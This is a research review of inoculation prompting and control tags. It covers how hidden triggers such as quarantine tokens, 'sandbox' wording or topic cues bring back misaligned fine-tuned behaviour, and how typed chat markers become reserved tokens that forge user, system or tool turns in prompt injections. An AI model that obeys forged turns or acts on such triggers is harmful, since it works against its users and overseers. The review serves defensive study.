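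Conditionalization is bad for security because it suggests that developers can't avoid a trigger by choosing a bland prompt. Rephrasing doesn't remove the trigger either. When Africa and Holmes tried rephrasing on a dataset of dangerous sports advice, the original English label still led to misaligned answers.

Another remedy is to show the model good behaviour without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of examples that were free of the bad trait, gave them various ordinary system prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They inoculated only the other examples. Compared with ordinary inoculation, the models kept more of the good trait and showed less of the bad one under prompts that did not ask for it, but they still showed the bad trait on request. Africa and Holmes tested the same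 method on newer models and found 12 to 32% misaligned answers when they restored the label, excluding cases where the untrained model already obeyed it.

### Are inoculated models still safer than uninoculated ones?

Supporters of the method can argue that a model with a trigger is better than one that misbehaves all the time, and the data from Dubiński and colleagues mostly supports this. In the table, the inoculated models were trained on requests that gave an acceptable reason for the bad code or advice, while the uninoculated models were trained on plain requests. Both groups were then tested with the same classroom wording.

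| Training data and model | Who wrote the bad answers | Inoculated, with trigger | Uninoculated, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 | Claude | 8.0% | 64.1% |
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 44.5% |
| Bad security advice, GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 11.6% | 67.8% |
| Bad security advice, GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 65.9% |
| Bad security advice, Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | 3.3% | 57.8% |
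| Bad security advice, Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 1.3% | 45.6% |

Even without the classroom wording, the uninoculated models gave misaligned answers 28.7 to 76.8% of the time, so an attacker would hardly need a trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, inoculation also lowered emergent misalignment in models with 6.9 billion parameters, from about 7% to 0.2 or 0.3%, and some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present.

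The reply doesn't hold in every case. The Hitler persona appeared in nearly all answers from inoculated models that received the original prompt, compared with 31% for uninoculated models with no prompt. With Obvious Lies, inoculated and uninoculated versions of Qwen3-32B trained on the most surprising answers were about equally misaligned under the trigger. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they inoculated were more willing to show the bad behaviour on request than uninoculated ones. One of the two, Qwen 2.5, also complied more with unrelated harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses.

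The right comparison also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the bad examples will be in the training data anyway, inoculating them usually reduces the harm, even when someone knows the trigger. If the developer could leave them out, the inoculated model should be compared with one trained without them.

### What do small experiments show about production models?

The experiments show that a fine-tuned model can pass a standard test and still have a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem after mixing bad examples with harmless ones, so inoculation isn't the only cause. As with Korbak and colleagues' tags, a low rate of bad behaviour by default doesn't rule out a trigger, whatever the model's size.

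The rates that Dubiński and colleagues report may not carry over to Anthropic's models. They call their setup a toy setting, and it differs from Anthropic's in several ways that probably make triggers stronger. They used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers the model had not written and mostly without reasoning, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own answers (on-policy training) and reasoned throughout. According to Dubiński and colleagues, when MacDiarmid's group instead fine-tuned a model on old training episodes rewritten to include an inoculation prompt, it still became misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent. That fits the idea that on-policy training explains part of Anthropic's better result.

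How specific the prompt is may also matter. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general inoculation prompts worked well for Anthropic in reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers with the prompt present, so even vague permission to cheat shapes them. In supervised fine-tuning the answers already exist, so the developer has to find a prompt that fits them.

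Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against because models associate it less strongly with evil than they do insecure code or a Nazi identity. As support, they compare a rate of nearly 100% for the Hitler persona with up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for Obvious Lies. The comparison is weak evidence because the first figure measures how often a model gives a name, while the other two measure how often it gives misaligned answers.

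Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to prevent a model from tying its behaviour to the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in reinforcement learning, reports that two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. However, the prompt told them about the loophole, so the high rate doesn't show whether training had made them more likely to obey the prompt.

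Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid's group ran each test with its usual system prompt and without the one from training. Anthropic's 75 to 90% reduction therefore describes only default behaviour and does not show whether the training prompt leaves a usable trigger in Claude. To measure a trigger, someone would have to restore the training prompt or try prompts that resemble it. A developer can also train the model to answer normally when the prompt returns, as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does.

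There is some evidence that misalignment can depend on context after production-style training. MacDiarmid's group gave safety training on chat conversations to models that had learned reward hacking. This removed the misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

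## Can the tagged behaviour return without the tag?

The inoculation prompts in the previous experiments were English sentences, so many other sentences resembled them in wording or meaning. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this overlap by tying bad behaviour to an invented token. The behaviour still came back when the system prompt contained an ordinary word with a related meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers in models whose training data had no tags.

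### Why an invented token might help

A new token has no meaning before training, so the developer can define it entirely through the training documents, and ordinary prompts should have nothing in common with it. The developer can also block the model from generating the token, so that the model can't create the bad context itself partway through an answer. Korbak and colleagues did this with their "bad" token.

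An inoculation prompt relies on what the model already knows about the trait, so a token with no meaning can't work as one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used midtraining to teach the model what their token meant before they showed it any harmful conversations.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2026) had already given some reason to doubt that such a token would stay separate from ordinary language. The researchers taught language models new words by training only the vector of each new word. The words could control traits such as flattery and incorrect answers, and the models could also describe each word's meaning in plain English. If a model can describe a token in English, that description might have some of the token's effect.

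### Teaching a model about quarantine

O'Brien and colleagues call their method Inoculation Midtraining. They midtrained the 120-billion-parameter base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on about 300 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems in a quarantine context. They then gave the model the chat training and risky-advice fine-tuning described earlier. The chat conversations never mentioned quarantine. In the fine-tuning conversations, an assistant gave dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, and each conversation began with a system prompt containing the quarantine token in one of 64 phrasings. The researchers then tested the model with a system prompt that only identified it as an AI assistant.

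The documents were mostly transcripts with commentary. In one, a user who has been lifting weights reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI suggests rest and painkillers. A researcher explains in a note that this advice is deliberately harmful, and that outside quarantine the AI would have told the user to seek emergency care. In other documents, AI systems deceived people, resisted shutdown or helped malicious users.

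The instructions for generating the documents banned the English word "quarantine" except in the token's spelling. The tokenizer turned that spelling into a single new number, so the documents never used the ordinary word to explain the token.

O'Brien and colleagues also made versions of the risky advice in German, capitals, Shakespearean English and verse. A successful method would let the model keep the writing style while the risky advice stayed quarantined.

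### How much the method helped

Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had skipped the midtraining. On six other tests, which covered forbidden requests, deception and the model's stated goals, the average rate of misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. The writing styles mostly carried over.

The result depended on the documents. A model that received the same system prompts but no midtraining, with the token's spelling split into ordinary tokens, was no safer than one trained without any system prompt. The subject of the documents mattered less. O'Brien and colleagues wrote alternative sets in which quarantine made an AI do something harmless, such as relate every question to baking, and these still reduced misalignment by an average of about 9 percentage points on risky advice and 13 on the other tests.

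In these experiments, ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the invented token on risky advice and about equally well on the other tests.

The behaviour also remained in the model. When the researchers put the token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose sharply, to roughly the level of the unprotected model under the same prompt. It rose to a similar level in models trained on documents that described only harmless behaviour in quarantine. This suggests that the fine-tuning on risky advice tied the behaviour to the token, regardless of what the documents said.

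### Ordinary words that had the token's effect

O'Brien and colleagues then told the model in English, without the token, that it was in "quarantine", "simulation" or "sandbox" mode.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

When the prompt included the word "quarantine", the model gave risky advice about as often as the model without midtraining did under a plain prompt, so midtraining no longer helped on that task. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were the same under all four prompts, at 0% and 2%. This means that neither the words nor the documents produce bad advice without that fine-tuning.

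The model probably made the connection through meaning. The documents describe a controlled setting in which researchers bring out bad behaviour to study it, and "sandbox" and "simulation" are common names for such a setting. But the test prompts also shared a sentence pattern with some training prompts, a statement that the assistant was in a certain mode. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report a test with an unrelated word in the same sentence, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the pattern. The three words had different effects, which suggests that the pattern doesn't explain all of it.

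An application developer could trigger this by accident. Someone who runs a coding agent in a sandbox might well mention the sandbox in the system prompt because the agent needs to know about it. It is less clear whether a chat user could do the same, because the researchers put these words only in the system prompt.

### Other model sizes and amounts of data

O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their method on the 120-billion-parameter model, and it worked less well on two others from the same family. It had no consistent benefit in the 30-billion-parameter model. In the 550-billion-parameter model, it significantly reduced misalignment on the other tests but hardly changed the rate of risky advice. In that model, documents about harmless behaviour also worked about as well as documents about harmful behaviour.

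Adding more documents did not reliably help either. The researchers trained nine versions of the 120-billion-parameter model on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of quarantine documents. The smallest amount had little effect. The best result came at 300 million tokens, with 26% risky advice and 19% misalignment on the other tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates had risen to 38% and 26%.

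One possible reason is that each document both demonstrates bad behaviour and restricts it to quarantine. With enough documents, the examples of bad behaviour might influence the model more than the restriction does. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite work on "negation neglect", models' difficulty in learning negated or conditional statements from documents.

The reported tests with "sandbox" and the other two words cover only the main fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether a larger model or a different amount of data would change the leak.

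### When a formatting request becomes a trigger

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers to requests for advice, with the quarantine token in the system prompt, and another model rewarded it for dangerous answers. Misalignment rose almost to the maximum when the model had no protection. With documents that covered all three kinds of bad behaviour, the model's misalignment without the token stayed close to zero in every training run. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

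This success was fragile. Training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions often gave different results, and a second model midtrained on 300 million tokens did much worse than the first.

The researchers had prevented the model from producing the token, but it still referred to quarantine. During early training, it made up names such as "elcome mode" and attributed its dangerous advice to that mode. The researchers changed the scoring so that such answers earned nothing, but later models still sometimes described themselves as "quarantined" when the token was in their prompt. A model that can't produce the token may therefore still describe the context in other words, and that description becomes part of the text it continues.

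In a second version, each request for advice came with formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks or putting a title in double brackets. The model earned half its reward for dangerous advice and half for following those rules. It learned to follow the rules equally well with and without the token, as the researchers had hoped.

But the formatting rules had also become a trigger. When the researchers removed the token and added new rules of the same kind to their test questions, misalignment rose. The effect was much smaller in models trained with inoculation prompting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt already explains the bad behaviour within the conversation, so there is less left for the model to associate with the format.

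This trigger is easier to set off than the word "sandbox" in a system prompt. The rules were part of the question, and people often ask for a particular format without meaning to make a model misbehave.

### Poisonous fish recipes

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on mixed data, the bad examples had no labels but shared a subject or format.

In the clearest case, researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 3,000 fish and seafood recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient or another dangerous step, and 3,000 safe recipes without fish or seafood. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of these in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were dangerous. A recipe was dangerous exactly when it contained fish or seafood, so the presence of these ingredients worked as a perfect label.

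They then asked their usual eight open questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a connection to fish or the sea. None of the questions asked for a recipe. These are the results they highlight for GPT-4o, trained on 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Ordinary version | Version about fish or the sea |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
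| What to do about boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

*Share of misaligned answers.*

These rates are low and, with 100 answers sampled per question, may reflect only a few answers. Still, they rose with the share of poisonous recipes, and the effect appeared in both models. The effect also extended beyond the training data, since a model that had seen only bad recipes gave bad answers about other subjects when the sea came up.

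In the detailed results from Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, although they write that ordinary questions brought out none at any mixture. The bad behaviour was therefore only partly confined to the subject of fish in that model.

### Insecure code among harmless conversations

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so the bad and harmless examples looked completely different. They tested the models with no system prompt and with one that asked for each answer as text inside a Python template.

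| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

*Share of misaligned answers to the eight open questions.*

Without the coding prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the coding prompt, misaligned answers still appeared when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. A developer who ran only the standard test would wrongly conclude that adding a small amount of harmless conversation had almost solved the problem.

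Other cues also worked, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly. After it was trained on a mixture that contained bad security advice, a request in the user's message to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to raise misalignment. Any user could write such a request.

### Harmless training afterwards

Developers often try to correct a model's behaviour with a final round of good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models first on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations.

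This worked much better than mixing. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned. The remaining cases came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt, so some of the behaviour remained, but it was about fifty times rarer than in the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code.

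The result held with a different set of harmless conversations. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 harmless conversations. None of these conversations was meant to teach the model to behave well under the coding prompt, which may be why the misalignment lasted longer with that prompt than without it.

These experiments had no control tags, so applying their results to tagged data is an extrapolation. Suppose a developer puts a "bad" token before abusive posts, and most of those posts come from gaming forums. The model could associate abuse with talk about games as well as with the token. Whether it does may depend on how much the subject of a post helps the model predict abuse when the token is already there, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test.

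### A simple model of a hidden context

One way to understand these results is to suppose that the network estimates which kind of training text it is continuing. The following calculation is a simplified model of that idea, not an established mechanism. O'Brien and colleagues say their work does not explain the mechanism.

Suppose there are two contexts, a good one and a bad one, and the network never learns directly which one it is in. Before it reads any cue, it gives the bad context a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. It then reads a word that was fifty times as common in the bad context as in the good one. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by fifty:

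(1 / 99) × 50 = 50 / 99

The probability of the bad context is now

50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

If the network gives harmful answers 60% of the time in the bad context and never in the good one, the word raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.6% to about 20%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability of the bad context to 96%.

The mixture described in the discussion of "good" and "bad" tokens also applies to contexts that nobody labelled. A control tag is only a very strong cue, so blocking it removes just one source of evidence. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to features such as code templates, and that the usual remedies mostly reduce the general part.

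### Results that fit the model

The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. Under the hidden-context model, the network might already have inferred quarantine from these words, but it had not yet learned to give dangerous advice in that context. After the fine-tuning, the same inference led to harmful answers.

In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of plain questions. When the training data also included some harmless conversations, the rate fell below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was still insecure code. These results also fit the explanation that a prompt brings out the behaviour trained in the context it most resembles. A plain question looks like the start of a harmless conversation, so it should strongly favour the good behaviour, but only if the training data contains such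 conversations.

The model can also explain why the results differed little between 20% and 90% insecure code. That change multiplies the initial odds of the bad context by 36, yet GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%. The model predicts this if, with 20% insecure code, the coding prompt already made the bad context about 90% probable, and if roughly a quarter of answers in that context are misaligned. However, both of these values were chosen to match the results, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

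Kwon and colleagues offer some evidence from models' internal states. Besides their tests of bad advice, they trained models to write in a foreign language and in capitals, with an inoculation prompt about capitals. They then tried other system prompts, such as instructions to write like an announcement. The closer a prompt brought a model's internal state to its average state in training, the more often the capitals returned, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 in the two model sizes. Similarity between the prompts' wording was a poor predictor, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.19.

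We would expect this if different cues led the network to infer the same context. But Kwon and colleagues measured the internal state just before the answer began, and for capitals they used a layer near the network's output. The state there may show only that the network is about to write a capital letter, whatever the reason. They describe their results as correlational and did not alter the internal state to see whether the behaviour changed.

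Removing the cue from training should also remove some of the triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* supports this. The paper used a small add-on to the network, instead of a prompt, to produce the unwanted trait during training, and removed the add-on before deployment. The unexpected triggers were much weaker than with inoculation prompting. This method would not necessarily help with the fish recipes, where the cue is in the examples themselves.

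### Results that don't fit

**Negated cues** are the most obvious difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues took three models trained with reinforcement learning and told them, in a sentence containing the token, that they were *not* in quarantine mode. A model that processed the negation correctly should have behaved as it would in the good context. One model was misaligned on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but did better on the open questions, and the third did better on both sets. None avoided misaligned behaviour entirely.

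Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model it writes insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. They describe this as mysterious, since the statement was not in the model's training data. The hidden-context model explains it easily, because the statement describes that data. But Kwon and colleagues point out that telling the model it writes *secure* code can have the same effect.

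The hidden-context model could still hold if the network responds to a word or topic and ignores the rest of the sentence. In training, the quarantine token always came before dangerous advice, and no example showed a negated prompt followed by a good answer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues make a related point about inoculation prompts, which leave a model to infer where the bad behaviour should stop. But this explanation makes the hidden-context model less useful, because it can no longer predict from a prompt's meaning whether the prompt is dangerous.

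A less obvious problem is that one of the comparison models mostly ignored a perfect cue. During its fine-tuning on risky advice, every system prompt contained the quarantine token's spelling as ordinary text. This text distinguished the risky advice from all its other training, so the model should have learned to give such advice only when the prompt contained the text. Riché and Warncke found that models sometimes do this even with arbitrary prompts. But this model gave risky advice widely without the text. The calculation assumes that the network has already divided its training into two contexts, and doesn't explain when a network will do so.

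**More insecure code** in the mixture should also make the bad context consistently more probable. GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt did rise with the share of insecure code. But on a question about what the model would wish for, misaligned answers became less common at some higher shares. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference was too large to be noise.

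The calculation does not include the order of training. Harmless conversations helped far more when they came after the insecure code than when the researchers mixed the two. This suggests that later training weakened the bad behaviour itself, or its connection to code, and did not merely make the bad context seem less likely.

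## Can a user type a reserved token into an ordinary text box?

The triggers in the previous experiments were ordinary words and topics, which no provider can keep out of a prompt. A provider could, in principle, stop users from typing a reserved token. But the software many people use to run open models turns typed markers into reserved tokens by default, while some hosted services reject or ignore those markers.

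Most of the evidence comes from two studies published in September 2026, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Zhan and colleagues. Both tested the markers that separate messages in a conversation, not quality or safety tags.

### How typed characters become a reserved token

When a message arrives, the server usually inserts it into the chat template, which produces one long string. The tokenizer then processes this string in two steps:

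1. It looks for exact matches with a table of added tokens, the entries that developers have put into the vocabulary by hand, and replaces each match with that entry's number.
2. It splits the remaining text into ordinary words and pieces of words.

The template relies on the first step to turn its own markers into reserved tokens. But nothing in the string shows who wrote which part, so if a user types a marker, the tokenizer converts that into a reserved token too.

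The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares this conversion to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command (quoted in Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*).

The same characters could also reach the model as ordinary tokens, as with the Qwen3 marker described earlier. Whoever runs the tokenizer decides which, often by leaving the default settings unchanged. Zhan and colleagues checked six chat and tool markers in vLLM 0.11.0, a common program for serving open models, and all six reached the model as reserved tokens, from both user messages and tool results.

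Typed text can also produce reserved tokens other than conversation markers. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a text-only prompt could spell out vLLM's placeholders for images and video. The server then looked for image data that did not exist and could crash. Version 0.20.0 fixed the flaw, which affected only the server's availability.

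### The usual protective option

Many open models use software from the company Hugging Face, whose tokenizers have an option to split special tokens into ordinary pieces. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation lists this option as off by default.

The option applies only to tokens with "special" status. Developers can also add tokens without that status, and the tokenizer still reads each of those as a single token when the option is on. Hugging Face's general function for adding tokens makes them non-special unless the developer specifies otherwise. A developer who added a "bad" tag this way and switched on the option could therefore wrongly believe that users couldn't enter the tag.

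To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, at least one control token and a tokenizer that would load safely. They ran sample conversations through each template to find the reserved tokens it uses. They then put the spellings of those tokens into a user message, on their own, inside sentences and in several Unicode forms.

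All 256 tokenizers converted at least one spelling into a reserved token. With the option on, 56.6% still did. The results differed greatly by developer:

| Developer or model family | Tokenizers | Still convert with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |

Yang and colleagues found that 99.6% of the tokenizers also converted typed markers into reserved tokens when the text went through the library's function for applying a chat template. Willison had hoped that function would prevent the conversion.

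The tokens the option leaves whole are mostly the markers around tool calls, tool results and written-out reasoning. This matters because an outsider's text enters an agent through tool results. Zhan and colleagues did a separate count of 400 popular chat models, which shared 67 tokenizer configurations. The option left such markers whole in 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models. The two counts probably cover many of the same models, but the researchers used different tests, and both found the gap in more than half of the models.

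### Reserved tokens with no text form

Yang and colleagues propose nameless tokenization, in which a reserved token keeps its number and its learned vector but has no spelling. The software writes the template's reserved tokens directly as numbers and encodes messages with a copy of the tokenizer whose table of added tokens is empty.

Write C for the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, and E(t) for the tokens that the second tokenizer produces from a text t. The method guarantees that

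E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

With nameless tokenization, no message can contain a reserved token, whatever the user types, and the provider doesn't need a list of forbidden spellings. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations on the markers' spellings. Standard tokenization produced a reserved token from 27.3% of them, the usual option reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization produced none.

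Markers without a text form have precedents. In Google's SentencePiece tokenizer, according to the notebook *sentencepiece python module example*, control symbols only reserve token numbers, whereas "user defined" symbols can appear in the text. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes markers that exist only as numbers, so that users can't inject them. But when Yang and colleagues ran Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with standard tokenization, typed markers became reserved tokens. The design helps only if the software serving the model implements it.

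Emptying the table is also not always enough. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that five of the tool markers in the open model Kimi-K2 belong to its ordinary vocabulary, so the second step of tokenization could produce them. They had to exclude those five token numbers explicitly. A quality tag could have the same problem if its developer built it into the vocabulary before pretraining.

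Nameless tokenization has little effect on ordinary tasks. Without an attack, the models averaged 88.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% with standard tokenization, and the difference came from random variation in one model. Zhan and colleagues' encoder changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs.

The alternative is to filter messages by deleting the markers, replacing them with a placeholder or swapping in similar-looking characters. Filtering damages text that legitimately contains markers, such as a log that a programmer wants help with. When Yang and colleagues asked the models to copy, inspect or edit such text, accuracy was 59.9% with nameless tokenization, at most 24.1% with a filter and 8.5% with standard tokenization.

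### Did forged messages stop working?

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the method stops attacks. They gave five open models 296 simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and hid an instruction in the text that told the model to reply with a particular code. Only the markers before the instruction varied.

In the forged user turn, the text appears to end the user's message, adds a short fake reply from the assistant, and starts a new user message with the hidden instruction. The other forgeries imitate a system message or a tool result.

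| What came before the hidden instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

*Average attack success rate. The last row covers only the two models whose templates have a tool role.*

For the forged user turn, the researchers separated the effect of the markers' appearance from the effect of the reserved tokens. With nameless tokenization, the markers look the same but reach the model as ordinary text. Compared with no marker, their appearance therefore adds

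92.8 − 62.4 = 30.4 percentage points

and turning them into reserved tokens adds only

99.9 − 92.8 = 7.1 percentage points

Models infer who is speaking from how text sounds as well as from its role tags, which helps explain why appearance matters so much (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*).

The 7.1 points probably understate what reserved tokens can do. On four of the five models, the attack already succeeded at least 98% of the time with markers in ordinary text, so reserved tokens could add at most two points. On Ministral-3-8B, they raised the success rate from 67.2% to 100%. The result also depends on the hidden instruction. With a different instruction, presented as a verification step, reserved tokens lowered the average success rate from 92.0% to 90.8%.

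Forged system turns became more successful under nameless tokenization. The success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, though it fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. With reserved tokens, the forgery moves the instruction into a separate system message and then opens an empty user message. Yang and colleagues point out that under nameless tokenization, the same text stays inside the user message that the model is answering, which may be why more models obeyed it.

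The drop in the success rate of forged tool results comes almost entirely from Qwen3.8-27B, where it fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. On Ministral-3-8B, the forgery hardly ever worked with either method.

### When the system prompt also defends

In those tests, the system prompt described only the task. Yang and colleagues repeated them after adding an instruction to the system prompt to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

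| Model | No marker | Forged user turn, standard | Forged user turn, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

*Attack success rate with the defensive sentence. The "no marker" column uses standard tokenization.*

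On Llama and Ministral, the sentence stopped nearly all the plain instructions, but a forged user turn still succeeded almost every time. The sentence applies to the user's message, and the forgery makes the instruction appear to be in a new message. Removing the reserved tokens cut the success rate by about half on Llama and three quarters on Ministral. On Qwen3.8-27B, it cut the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%.

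The tokenizer fix therefore helps most when the model already resists plain instructions. GPT-OSS-20B obeyed the hidden instruction with or without markers, so changing how the markers were encoded made no useful difference. Gemma followed the defensive sentence well enough that the fix could add little.

### The same text in two encodings

To measure the effect of reserved tokens in tool results, Zhan and colleagues used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The attacker asks for a harmful action in the "direct harm" cases and for the user's data in the "data stealing" cases. An attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool.

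The attacker's text contained a forged system message. The researchers kept every character the same and changed only whether the markers reached the model as reserved tokens or ordinary ones.

Splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, by 7 to 33 tokens, and an unusual sequence of tokens can itself change a model's behaviour. To control for this, they made a third version that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result, until it had the same number of tokens as the version with split markers. They define the identity gap as

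Δ = success rate with reserved tokens and matched length − success rate with split markers

| Model | Reserved tokens | Reserved, matched length | Split markers | Gap, direct harm | Gap, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 39.3 |

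*The first three columns of rates are for direct harm, with 400 cases per model. Gaps are in percentage points.*

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the first two versions never differed by more than 1.7 points. Placing the extra splits right beside the markers did not explain the gap either. On three of the four model families, changing only the encoding lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points. On Llama, the forgery with split markers succeeded less often than the same instruction with plain-word role labels, which succeeded 51.6% of the time.

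Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of only 8 points on direct harm and no significant gap on data stealing. It writes out its reasoning before acting, which seems to let it recognise the forged message from the text alone. With the reasoning switched off, the success rate with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap widened to about 50 points.

InjecAgent measures only the model's next tool call. On AgentDojo, which tests complete multi-step tasks, the gap was smaller, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Reserved tokens also made a difference for the tool markers that the usual option leaves whole, with gaps of 9 to 20 points on the four models tested.

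### A token's text and its learned vector

The versions differ only in the vectors that the model looks up for the markers. During post-training, a reserved marker's vector appears only at real boundaries between messages. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this vector comes to signal the start of a new message, and that split markers lack this signal.

An experiment tested this by keeping every token in place and replacing only the vectors at the marker positions. Using the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces did not restore the attack, which succeeded 58.4% of the time on Llama, compared with 98.2% with the original vectors. Using the vector of a reserved token with a different function gave 96.1%, so the effect doesn't depend on having exactly the right marker. Ordinary tokens with similar learned vectors can sometimes stand in for reserved ones, so a tokenizer fix does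 not remove the effect completely.

Instruction tuning creates this preference. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions by the raw scores they gave the attacker's tool and the user's tool. All three tuned versions favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers were reserved tokens, and none of the base models did.

### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

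Yang and colleagues found that reserved tokens added 7 points to a forged user turn, whereas Zhan and colleagues found gaps of up to 66 points. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups tested, suggest that the difference comes mainly from the setting:

| Setting | Effect of reserved tokens on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Forged user turn, task-only system prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 0.3 points |
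| Forged user turn, defensive system prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 48.3 points |
| Forged system turn in a tool result (Zhan and colleagues) | 50.2 to 58.2 points |

Users' messages normally contain instructions. With no defensive sentence, Llama obeyed 63% of the plain instructions there and nearly all of those that merely looked like a new message. A tool result is supposed to contain data, so the model has more reason to ignore an instruction in it unless something marks the start of a new message. The defensive sentence gives the model a similar reason to ignore instructions in a user's message.

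The location of the forged turn could also explain why removing reserved tokens made the attack more successful in one study and less successful in the other. Once the markers are ordinary text, the instruction is part of the user's message in Yang and colleagues' test, but part of a tool result in Zhan and colleagues'. The attacks also had different goals, and getting a model to print a harmless code is easier than getting it to call a harmful tool.

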